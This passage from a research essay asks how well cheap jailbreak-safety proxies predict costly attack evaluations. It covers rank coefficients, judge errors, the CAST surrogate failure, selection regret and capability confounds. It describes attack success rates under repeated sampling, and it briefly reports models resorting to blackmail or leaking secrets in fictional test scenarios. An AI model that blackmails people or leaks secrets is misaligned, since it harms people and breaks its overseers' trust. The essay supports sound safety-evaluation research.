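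τ_AP = [2/(n − 1)] × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1

Tau-AP scores each position below first by the fraction of the models ranked above it that belong above it, then averages these scores and rescales the result to run from -1 to 1. Second place has only one model above it, so an error there loses the whole score for that position, while a single error in tenth place loses only a ninth. If a proxy ranks ten models perfectly except for swapping one neighbouring pair, Kendall's tau is 0.96 wherever the swap occurs. Tau-AP is 0.98 if the swap is between the last two models and 0.78 if it is between the first two.

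*Rank-biased overlap* compares the two lists at increasing depths. Let A(d) be the share of models that the two top-d lists have in common. The score is a weighted average in which each further depth counts for less:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A(d)

In rank-biased overlap (RBO), the parameter p sets how quickly the weights fall with depth. With p = 0.7, the first three depths carry about 66% of the weight, and swapping the top two models lowers RBO by 0.3. RBO runs from 0 to 1 and tau from −1 to 1, so an RBO of 0.5 is not equivalent to a tau of 0.5.

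In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) applied both measures to relevance labels from GPT-4. They ranked the search systems submitted to five years of a TREC competition, first with human judgments and then with GPT-4's. They scored the systems by average precision (AP), which rewards placing relevant documents early, and by NDCG, which also accounts for degrees of relevance.

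| Year | AP: tau | AP: tau-AP | AP: RBO | NDCG: tau | NDCG: tau-AP | NDCG: RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 2020 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 2021 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 2022 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 2023 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

Otero and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's labels can't identify the best systems. The AP results support this well, since tau-AP was between 0.08 and 0.15 below tau in every year. The NDCG results are less clear, since tau-AP was at most 0.08 below tau, and in 2021 the labels identified the leading systems almost perfectly. Some of the disagreement probably has nothing to do with GPT-4, because the human and machine labels covered different search topics.

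A coefficient also doesn't show how far any single system has moved. In 2020, the tau of 0.90 under NDCG met the conventional threshold, yet only 13 of the 59 systems kept their rank. Across the five years, some systems moved by more than 40 places.

### Scores at the floor

Cheap safety tests often record no harmful compliance at all. Suppose one model complies with 0.5% of plain harmful requests and another with 1%, and treat the requests as independent. If an evaluator sends each model 300 requests, the safer one has a 22% chance of refusing them all (0.995³⁰⁰) and the less safe one a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰). The test puts the two models in the right order only about two times in three. Otherwise it ties or reverses them, with roughly equal probability. The evaluator would need about 1,600 requests per model for a 95% chance of getting the order right.

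A measured rate of zero also doesn't show that the true rate is zero. A model that complies with 1% of requests will comply with none of 300 about one time in 20, so the 95% upper limit on the rate after such a result is close to 1%. If the model complies with none of 25 requests, the limit is about 11%.

The usual coefficients penalise ties at the floor only lightly. Kendall's tau has a common variant for ties, tau-b:

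τ_b = (C − D) / √[(P − T₁)(P − T₂)]

Here P is the total number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied on the proxy and on the reference evaluation. Suppose four of ten models score zero on the proxy, and the proxy orders every other pair correctly. Six of the 45 pairs are tied. Tau-b is 0.93 and the Spearman correlation is 0.97, although the proxy can't order the four safest models, which may be the only ones a safety-conscious buyer would consider.

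### The limit set by noise

If a reference evaluation produces a somewhat different ranking each time someone runs it, no proxy can match it perfectly. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the effect on a correlation in 1904. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, gives the formula, which rearranges to:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

A measurement's *reliability* is its correlation with an independent repetition of itself. If two measurements have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the expected value of the observed correlation between them can't exceed √(r₁r₂), because the true correlation can't exceed 1. If repeated runs of the ensemble correlate at 0.9 and repeated runs of the proxy at 0.8, an evaluator should expect a correlation of at most about 0.85 between the ensemble and the proxy, even if both measure the same thing.

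A good proxy can therefore have a low coefficient. In one of Moss's examples, scores on two questionnaires about how schoolchildren see themselves correlated at only 0.57, but the questionnaires' reliabilities were 0.56 and 0.55, which puts the ceiling at about 0.555. After correction, the 95% interval for the true correlation ran from 0.89 to 1. Moss's interval allows for uncertainty in the reliabilities, which an older method treats as known exactly. The formula is for Pearson correlations and is only approximate for ranks.

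Evaluators seldom report how reliable a jailbreak test is. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured one part of that reliability, the effect of the judge's instructions. Zhang collected one reply from each of six models to each of 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then assessed every reply under each of 12 prompts. The prompts shared one definition of harm but differed in wording, in whether they gave the judge an expert persona, and in whether they asked it to break a reply into separate claims.

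The measured share of harmful replies from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, mostly because of wording alone rather than the persona or the method of assessment. The rankings of the six models were more stable, with a mean tau of 0.89 between prompts (95% interval 0.80 to 0.96). On average, two prompts disagreed on slightly less than one of the 15 pairs of models.

Almost all the disagreement was in the middle of the ranking. Zhang redrew the 400 requests at random 1,000 times and counted how often at least two prompts ranked a pair of models in opposite orders. This happened in 84% of the redraws for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 68% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek V3 came last under every prompt. Zhang describes MiniMax M2's first place as equally secure, but its order relative to GPT-4.1 flipped in 52% of the redraws. MiniMax's rates were also near zero, at 0.5%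 or less under all six prompts that asked for an overall assessment.

When Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models, the mean tau fell to 0.74. Each judge received different prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the wording. Even so, it is the closest counterpart to Voorhees's experiment with human assessors, from which retrieval researchers took their threshold of 0.9. Replacing the judge in the safety test changed the ranking considerably more than replacing the assessors changed the ranking of search engines. Six models are too few to derive a new threshold, but requiring 0.9 would be unrealistic if the judges for the proxy and the reference evaluation were chosen independently.

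Judges can also agree on the order of models while disagreeing about their scores. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents handle scientists' requests, three judge models put 1,602 runs in nearly the same order. Their concordance of 0.955 equals an average Spearman correlation of about 0.93. But two of the judges gave two of the nine AI models an average score of at least 8, while the third gave no model an average that high.

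### Shared requests and shared judges

The noise ceiling assumes that the errors in the two measurements are independent. If the measurements share requests or a judge, as in Beyer and colleagues' study and FAR.AI's, some errors affect both in the same way and raise the coefficient. A coefficient above the ceiling may therefore be a warning of shared errors.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions that are together sufficient for comparing two attack success rates. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. The second is that each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year survival rate fails the first condition, however many patients take part.

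The second condition fails easily when a judge makes different errors on different models. Call the share of harmful replies that a judge catches its hit rate, and the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags its false-alarm rate. Then, on average:

measured rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models, on each of which an attack actually succeeds for 50% of requests. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each model, but it makes different kinds of error on them, so the measured success rates are 46% for the first and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge detects 76% of successful attacks and counts 16% of failed attacks as successes on the first model, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

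Now suppose that an evaluator tests a proxy on the same two models with the same judge, and that both models comply with 2% of plain requests. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the measured compliance rates will be 17% for the first model and 31% for the second. The second model looks worse on both measurements, so the evaluator counts the pair as correctly ordered. But the models are equal on both, and the agreement comes entirely from the judge's errors. Error rates this high on plain refusals would be unusual, but smaller differences in error rates between models also matter when true compliance rates are close to zero.

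Some judges have treated one model differently from others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier observation that two judges, one based on rules and one on GPT-4, often mistook the distinctive safe responses of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Requiring two judges to agree, as Beyer and colleagues did, can't remove an error that both judges make. In information retrieval, Balog and colleagues found that language-model judges favour search systems that use language models.

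Faulty requests can have the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published collection of 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests in the political activities category clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. If the proxy and the reference evaluation both include such requests, they may agree partly because both measure how willing a model is to answer harmless questions.

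The first condition, conceptual coherence, matters because a proxy and a reference evaluation often allow different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat with published success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% rate was based on the most harmful-looking of 392 replies to each request, and the 31% rate on a single reply. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. In their own experiment with a smaller Llama 2 model, 83% of plain requests succeeded in at least one of 50 replies. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, although it used a different judge.

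The number of attempts can reverse the order of two models. Suppose model A always complies with 10% of requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 2% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. With one attempt per request, A complies with 10% of requests and B with 2%. With 50 attempts, A still complies with 10%, but B complies at least once with about 64%. How well a proxy that takes one reply agrees with a reference evaluation that counts the worst of hundreds therefore depends partly on how much each model's replies vary, which can't be seen in either ranking.

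### Pair accuracy with a margin

Rank coefficients treat a swap between two nearly identical models the same as a swap between a robust model and a fragile one. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the share of pairs that the proxy orders correctly, counting only pairs whose reference scores differ by at least a chosen margin. With no margin and no ties, this share is (1 + τ)/2.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, 2026) use this measure to test BenchPress, a method that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its known scores. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 capability benchmarks, hid half of each model's known scores, and checked whether the predictions put pairs of models in the right order. The accuracies below are medians across benchmarks.

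| Minimum gap in true score | Pairs ordered correctly | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|
| None (ties excluded) | 83.8% | 589,830 |
| 1 point | 86.3% | 561,283 |
| 2 points | 88.0% | 531,498 |
| 5 points | 92.1% | 454,090 |

The first row corresponds to a tau of about 0.68, which would be poor by information retrieval standards. The last row shows that BenchPress makes relatively few errors on models that clearly differ, so most of its errors are on close pairs. If the percentages were pooled figures instead of medians, they would imply an accuracy of only about 56% for models less than five points apart, barely better than guessing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that random variation in a model's answers can shift a benchmark score by one to three points between runs, so many of the closest pairs have no reliable order to predict.

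In many of BenchPress's pairs, one of the two scores was real, which made those pairs somewhat easier to order correctly. Pair accuracy also needs a baseline, since ranking models by price alone put 67% of pairs in the right order in *RehearsalBench*.

For a safety proxy, how much the reference evaluation's results vary when it is repeated suggests a suitable margin. With 300 independent requests per model and true success rates near 50%, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about eight percentage points between two equally robust models (a 95% range). Whether the proxy correctly orders a pair closer than that is therefore only weak evidence for or against it.

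A proxy can also show significant differences where the reference evaluation finds none. Otero and colleagues tested this using equal numbers of topics for the human and GPT-4 labels. Among the pairs of search systems that did not differ significantly under human labels, between 36% and 72% did under GPT-4's labels, depending on the year and the scoring method. Pair accuracy with a margin excludes pairs that tie in the reference evaluation, so an evaluator has to count these false differences separately.

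## Which decisions need only the order of the models

Evaluators use safety scores for at least four kinds of decision:

1. choosing the safest of several models
2. shortlisting a few models for costly testing
3. deciding whether one model is below a risk threshold
4. estimating how much a safeguard, such as a filter or a new training method, reduces risk

A reliable ranking can be enough to choose between models or shortlist them. Even perfect rank agreement is not enough to decide whether a model's risk exceeds a threshold, which requires knowing the level of that risk, or to measure the effect of a safeguard, which is the difference between two levels.

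### Why ranks don't give levels

Replacing every score with its square root, or with any other function that rises whenever the score rises, does not change the order of the models or any coefficient that depends only on ranks. In the table below, the reference rates in scenario 2 are the square roots of those in scenario 1 (√0.04 = 0.2, for example).

| Model | Proxy rate | Reference rate, scenario 1 | Reference rate, scenario 2 |
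|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 4% | 20% |
| B | 1% | 9% | 30% |
| C | 2% | 36% | 60% |
| D | 5% | 64% | 80% |

The proxy ranks the models perfectly in both scenarios, so the Spearman correlation and Kendall's tau are both 1. An evaluator who has only the proxy rates and these coefficients can't tell which scenario is real. This doesn't matter for choosing or shortlisting, because in both scenarios Model A is the safest and A and B are the two most promising candidates for further testing.

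Suppose the evaluator may approve only models that comply with fewer than 10% of requests under strong attack. A and B pass in scenario 1, but no model passes in scenario 2. Or suppose that model B is model C with a safeguard added. The safeguard cuts the reference rate by three quarters in scenario 1, from 36% to 9%, but only by half in scenario 2. The proxy rate falls from 2% to 1% in both scenarios.

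A high Pearson correlation doesn't show how high the reference rates are, because the correlation would stay the same if every reference rate were halved. An evaluator who needs the actual rates has to calibrate the proxy against measured reference rates.

Order isn't always enough for choosing a model, either. Developers usually care about usefulness as well as safety. If the safest checkpoint is also the least useful, they need to know how much less safe a more useful one is, which is again a difference between levels. A ranking is enough to shortlist the top three models for further testing, but shortlisting every model with a proxy rate below 2% requires a reason for choosing 2%.

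### Selection regret

*Selection regret* measures how much less safe a model chosen by proxy is than the safest candidate. It is the reference rate of the model that the proxy ranks safest, minus the lowest reference rate among the candidates. If the model ranked safest has a reference rate of 45% and the lowest rate is 10%, the regret is 35 percentage points.

Regret depends on the gaps between models, which rank coefficients ignore. Here are three panels of five models, each listed in the proxy's order from safest to least safe:

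| Panel | Reference rates in the proxy's order | Kendall's tau | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11%, 10%, 40%, 60%, 90% | 0.8 | 1 point |
| 2 | 45%, 10%, 50%, 60%, 90% | 0.8 | 35 points |
| 3 | 10%, 90%, 60%, 50%, 45% | −0.2 | 0 points |

On the first two panels, the proxy makes the same single error, swapping the two safest models. The swap is harmful only on panel 2, but even tau-AP would give both panels the same score. On panel 3, the proxy ranks the safest model first and the other four in reverse order, which doesn't matter to a buyer who wants only one model.

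An evaluator can calculate regret from the data that a rank-agreement study already collects. Beyer and colleagues use correlations to support their suggestion of choosing a training checkpoint with a proxy, but regret would measure more directly how much worse the chosen checkpoint might be than the best one. Noise in the reference evaluation tends to inflate estimated regret, because the lowest of several measured rates is low partly by chance.

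### What safety policies ask for

Developers' safety policies mostly require threshold decisions and judgments about safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes such policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic defined levels of capability and the mitigations that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each level. It promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those mitigations in place in time.

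The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), no longer makes that promise regardless of what other developers do. It still requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, the report must analyse the "remaining absolute risk" after mitigations and discuss whether Anthropic's models have crossed the relevant thresholds. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

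Other parts of the policy are comparative. Anthropic commits to keeping its filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier set of filters. If all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay its own models until it can. A trustworthy ranking would be enough to check either commitment. It wouldn't be enough for what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model's risks are relatively low given those other AI systems unavoidably pose, because that argument depends on how much risk the model adds.

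The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign the code define tiers of risk and decide whether each model's risks are acceptable. They must complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market. Throughout the model's life, they also run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, and investigate further if the results call for it. These lighter evaluations screen one model at a time, so the developer has to know which score should prompt a closer look, and a ranking doesn't provide that score.

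Under METR's *safety security framework*, a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developers compare measured risk with tiers they set in advance, then apply a safety margin that depends on how uncertain the measurement is. Ranks are not enough to apply this margin because they don't show how far a model's risk is from a tier.

The European code does allow one comparison between models. Developers must have independent external evaluators assess a model unless they can't find any after reasonable efforts or the model is "already proven comparably safe", in the words of the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes comparable benchmark performance as part of the test for comparable safety. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker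 imagines a company that trains three sizes of model together, shows that the largest is safe and applies similar mitigations to a smaller one.

Order can help with a threshold in such a case because the company already has a costly measurement of one model. If that model is below the threshold and the new one is safer, the new one is below it too. This argument depends on the proxy ranking this particular pair correctly. A coefficient for a varied panel is weak evidence that it will, since sibling models from one developer are likely to be close together in safety.

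### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have worked for decades on how to estimate an intervention's effect from a cheap measurement. A trial that counts deaths may need thousands of patients and several years. Researchers can finish sooner if they instead measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure, cholesterol or tumour size.

The biostatistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate for the true outcome only if a test of whether the treatments differ on the surrogate is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. To make this checkable, Prentice required that:

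λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the rate at which the true outcome occurs at time t, S is the history of the surrogate up to t, and x is the treatment. The equation means that once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate measurements, also knowing the treatment does not improve the prediction of the true outcome. Prentice also required the surrogate to carry some information about the true outcome.

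A high correlation between the proxy and the reference evaluation is relevant only to that additional requirement. To satisfy the equation, a given score on a jailbreak proxy would have to predict the same reference result for models with and without the safeguard. For example, if two groups of models comply with 2% of plain requests and only one group has the safeguard, strong attacks would have to succeed equally often on both.

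Later statisticians found the criterion incomplete. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* shows that the equation alone guarantees that a treatment that affects the true outcome also affects the surrogate, but a treatment could still improve the surrogate and do nothing for the patient. Prentice had dealt with this by excluding changes in the surrogate that leave the average risk unchanged, and accepted that researchers would have to justify the exclusion. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

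Fleming and DeMets (1996) write in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that "A correlate does not a surrogate make." Cancer patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours don't, but *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* criticises the inference that tumour shrinkage must therefore be a valid surrogate for survival. Fleming and DeMets describe a pooled analysis of almost 1,400 patients with advanced colorectal cancer, in which adding a second drug to the standard one raised the tumour response rate from 11% to 23% but hardly changed overall survival.

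### The CAST trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate involved ventricular arrhythmia, an irregular rhythm in the heart's lower chambers. According to Fleming and DeMets, it is associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications. Doctors reasoned that suppressing it after a heart attack would save lives. US regulators approved three drugs that suppressed it, for use in patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. No trial had yet tested whether the drugs reduced deaths.

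The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) did so. The investigators first gave the drugs to heart-attack survivors to see whether their arrhythmia responded, then randomly assigned those who responded to continue the drug or switch to a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the three drugs, 56 died, compared with 22 of 725 on the placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count, in NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo, or 8.3% against 3.5%.

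The drugs had suppressed the arrhythmia, at least initially, in every patient who entered the randomised comparison. Patients whose arrhythmia was easy to suppress had about a 40% lower risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest than those whose arrhythmia was hard to suppress, even though two of the drugs that suppressed it raised the risk.

### Changing a model's proxy score

Rank agreement across a panel of models shows that models with low proxy rates tend to be robust, but it doesn't establish that a safeguard which lowers a model's proxy rate makes that model more robust.

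*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that a surrogate can correlate perfectly with the true outcome within each treatment group and still lead to the wrong conclusion. The same could happen with jailbreaks. Suppose strong attacks succeed exactly ten times as often as direct prompting on models without a certain safeguard, and thirty times as often on models with it. The direct-prompting success rate, used as a proxy, then ranks every model correctly within each group. But if a developer adds the safeguard to a model and its direct-prompting success rate falls from 4% to 2%, the success rate of strong attacks rises from 40% to 60%.

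Safeguards that backfire like this may be rare, but it is easier to imagine one that achieves nothing, which would need a factor of twenty instead of thirty. For example, training a model to refuse familiar wordings of harmful requests could halve its compliance with plain requests and leave it just as vulnerable to disguised ones. The opposite error is also possible, because a defence designed to catch disguised requests might greatly reduce successful attacks without changing the direct-prompting rate. An evaluator relying on the proxy would then conclude that the defence didn't work.

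Researchers have to compare interventions to find out whether changes in a proxy predict changes in safety. Fleming and DeMets report such a comparison for HIV, using 16 large trials that measured both the CD4 cell count, a marker of immune health, and whether patients developed AIDS or died. The CD4 count improved significantly in seven of the eight trials in which the treatment helped patients, and in six of the eight in which it didn't. Someone who relied on the CD4 count would have judged nine of the 16 treatments correctly, only one more than expected from random guessing.

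The equivalent for AI would be to apply many safeguards to many models and compare the change in the proxy with the change in the reference evaluation. Beyer and colleagues' closest experiment to this uses circuit breakers. It provides better evidence about a safeguard's effect than their comparison across model families, but it tests only one method on one model.

Prentice warned that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure might work as a surrogate for comparing drugs that lower it, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* gives an example where such an extrapolation failed. Statins lower both cholesterol and the rate of cardiovascular events. Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but raised the rate of cardiac events in a randomised trial.

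### When a modest proxy is good enough

Fleming and DeMets still recommend surrogates for phase 2 trials, the smaller studies that help researchers decide whether to run a large trial of a treatment. A misleading result does less damage there because a later trial measures the true outcome. Shortlisting models works the same way if the evaluator runs the costly evaluation on every model before approving it. The proxy then only has to pick better candidates than the evaluator could find by other affordable means.

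Even a mediocre proxy can shortlist models for thorough testing. Suppose an evaluator has 20 models whose reference rates are five points apart, from 1% to 96%, and can thoroughly test only five of them. The thorough test correctly identifies the safest of the five, and regret is the difference between that model's reference rate and the rate of the safest of all 20.

| How the evaluator picks the five | Expected Kendall's tau of the proxy | Average regret |
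|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 12.5 points |
| Proxy separates the safer ten models from the other ten, but orders each half at random | 0.53 | 4.2 points |
| Proxy sorts the models into four correct bands of five, but orders each band at random | 0.79 | 0 points |

Neither proxy comes near the rank agreement of 0.9 that retrieval researchers expect, yet the weaker one removes two thirds of the regret from choosing at random and the better one removes all of it. With the ensemble that Beyer and colleagues used, testing five models would take about 30 days on one GPU, compared with 120 for all 20. Prompting all 20 directly would add less than two hours. But random choice is easy to beat. An evaluator may already have a ranking by size, price or the robustness of earlier versions, and a proxy is worth running only if it improves on that ranking.

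*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* is stricter than Fleming and DeMets and advises against drawing conclusions, even in preliminary trials, from a surrogate whose only validation is a high correlation. One danger is that screening can discard an effective treatment. Fleming and DeMets describe a trial of interferon-gamma for children with chronic granulomatous disease, whose immune cells fail to kill bacteria. The researchers planned to measure only whether the drug improved bacterial killing and a related chemical process. They extended the trial before it began, and found that the drug reduced serious infections by 70% with no detectable effect on either surrogate. Under the original plan, they would have rejected the drug.

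An evaluator looking for one safe model among many can usually tolerate a proxy error that drops a good candidate, since another may remain on the shortlist. The risk is much greater if a developer uses the proxy to decide which models can skip the costly evaluation and then releases them, because no later test would catch an unsafe one. Although this looks like shortlisting, the developer has in effect decided that every skipped model is below the risk threshold, and rank agreement can't support that decision.

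## When the models being ranked change

The new models an evaluator wants to rank with a proxy are usually more capable than those on the original panel, and some are near-copies of one another. Whether the proxy will still agree with the costly evaluation on these models depends largely on why the two agreed on the original panel.

### Capability as a common cause

More capable models do better on almost every test that involves knowledge or reasoning. If capability affects a model's score on both the proxy and the reference evaluation, the two rankings will agree even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose twelve models fall into three groups, with equal capability within each group:

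| Capability | Proxy ranks of the four models | Reference ranks of the same models | Spearman within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0 |
| Medium | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 5, 7 | 0 |
| Low | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10, 12, 9, 11 | 0 |

Across all twelve models, the Spearman correlation is 0.90 and Kendall's tau is 0.73. Within each group, the proxy misorders three of the six pairs, and both coefficients are zero. If next year's candidates are all as capable as the top group, the proxy will be useless for choosing between them. This is worse than range restriction, which weakens a good proxy's agreement on a narrow panel but doesn't remove it. Here the proxy measured only capability, which the evaluator could have taken from published benchmarks.

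A *partial correlation* estimates how well two measurements agree among equally capable models. Write r_xy for the correlation between proxy and reference, and r_xc and r_yc for their correlations with capability. Then:

r_xy·c = (r_xy − r_xc × r_yc) / √[(1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²)]

If all three correlations are 0.9, the partial correlation is only 0.47.

### Which safety benchmarks track capability

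In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this problem is. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models varied most. This single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variance. They then computed its Spearman correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

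| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
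| TAP, an automated jailbreak | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied track capability closely. They consider the benchmarks with negative correlations less open to abuse, because a developer can't raise those scores just by building a more capable model. But the sign of the correlation makes no difference for rank agreement. If capability were the only link between the sycophancy and biosecurity scores, they would still correlate at about 0.58, the product of their correlations with capability.

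The same calculation for the two jailbreak tests in the table gives only 0.13, so capability is a poor explanation for the much stronger agreement that Beyer and colleagues found between direct prompting and their ensemble. A more likely common cause is how thoroughly developers trained each model to refuse, which is at least close to what a safety proxy should measure.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) have since found a similar pattern in a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight benchmarks because of problems with their scores, and grouped the rest by the concept each is supposed to measure. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

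BBQ, one of the bias benchmarks, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. But capability did not explain how often models refused harmful or harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

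Desai and colleagues also found that rankings can agree because of how the benchmarks are built. Two benchmarks that both used an AI judge to score free-form answers tended to rank models alike, whether or not they were about the same concept.

### Correlations that depend on the panel

A benchmark's correlation with capability can change as more models are added. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks of AI agents' safety on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge among the first nine models, but 0.16 among 20 models.

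The same R-Judge score at first seemed to trade off against AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across 18. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

They also measured how often models resorted to blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. On the original 21 models, more capable models behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. On 19 models added later, the correlation was +0.07. The relation seems to have disappeared with newer models, but the samples are small, and the 95% interval for the difference in correlation between the original and combined panels includes zero. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' propensity for dangerous behaviour, likewise reports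 a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular chatbot rating.

A model's developer may matter more to its safety than its capability does. Wang and colleagues found sizeable safety differences between companies' models with similar knowledge scores. Within a company, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for the blackmail scenarios and +0.26 for jailbreaks. A proxy could therefore rank models from several companies well by separating cautious developers from careless ones, and still be unable to rank one company's models.

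### New and stronger models

Many cheap evaluations run a new model on a few questions and use earlier models' results to estimate its score on the whole benchmark. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, with results for at least 84 models on each benchmark. Each method could use 50 questions per new model.

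In the first experiment, they chose the earlier models at random, so that the new ones resembled them. In the second, the earlier models were the worst-performing half and the new ones were the best 30%, which is closer to what happens when a developer releases a better model. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models stronger than earlier ones |
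|---|---|---|
| Plain average over 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 such regressions | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Prediction with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regressions were among the best methods for similar models and among the worst for stronger ones. More questions hardly helped. With 200, the simple regression still had an error of 11.1 points on stronger models, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. The plain average doesn't use data from earlier models, so their peculiarities can't affect it. AIPW uses earlier models to predict the new model's result on every question, but then corrects the predictions by their average error on the 50 questions the new model has answered.

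Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each new model was to the earlier ones by counting how often they got the same questions right or wrong and correcting for chance. Nearly all the methods had larger errors on less similar models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos partly address this problem for BenchPress, their method for filling in missing benchmark scores. They use features of the model and the benchmark, along with how far different predictors disagree, to estimate when to trust a prediction.

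These are errors in predicted scores, not in rankings. A method that underestimates every strong model by 13 points still ranks those models correctly relative to each other, but it may misplace them relative to older models whose scores the evaluator already knows.

Direct prompting has the same weakness as the regressions, because its link to strong attacks is a pattern seen in earlier models. Running the strong attacks on a random sample of requests avoids that dependence. With Beyer and colleagues' ensemble, however, 50 requests would take about a day on one GPU, and the measured success rate would have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points either way.

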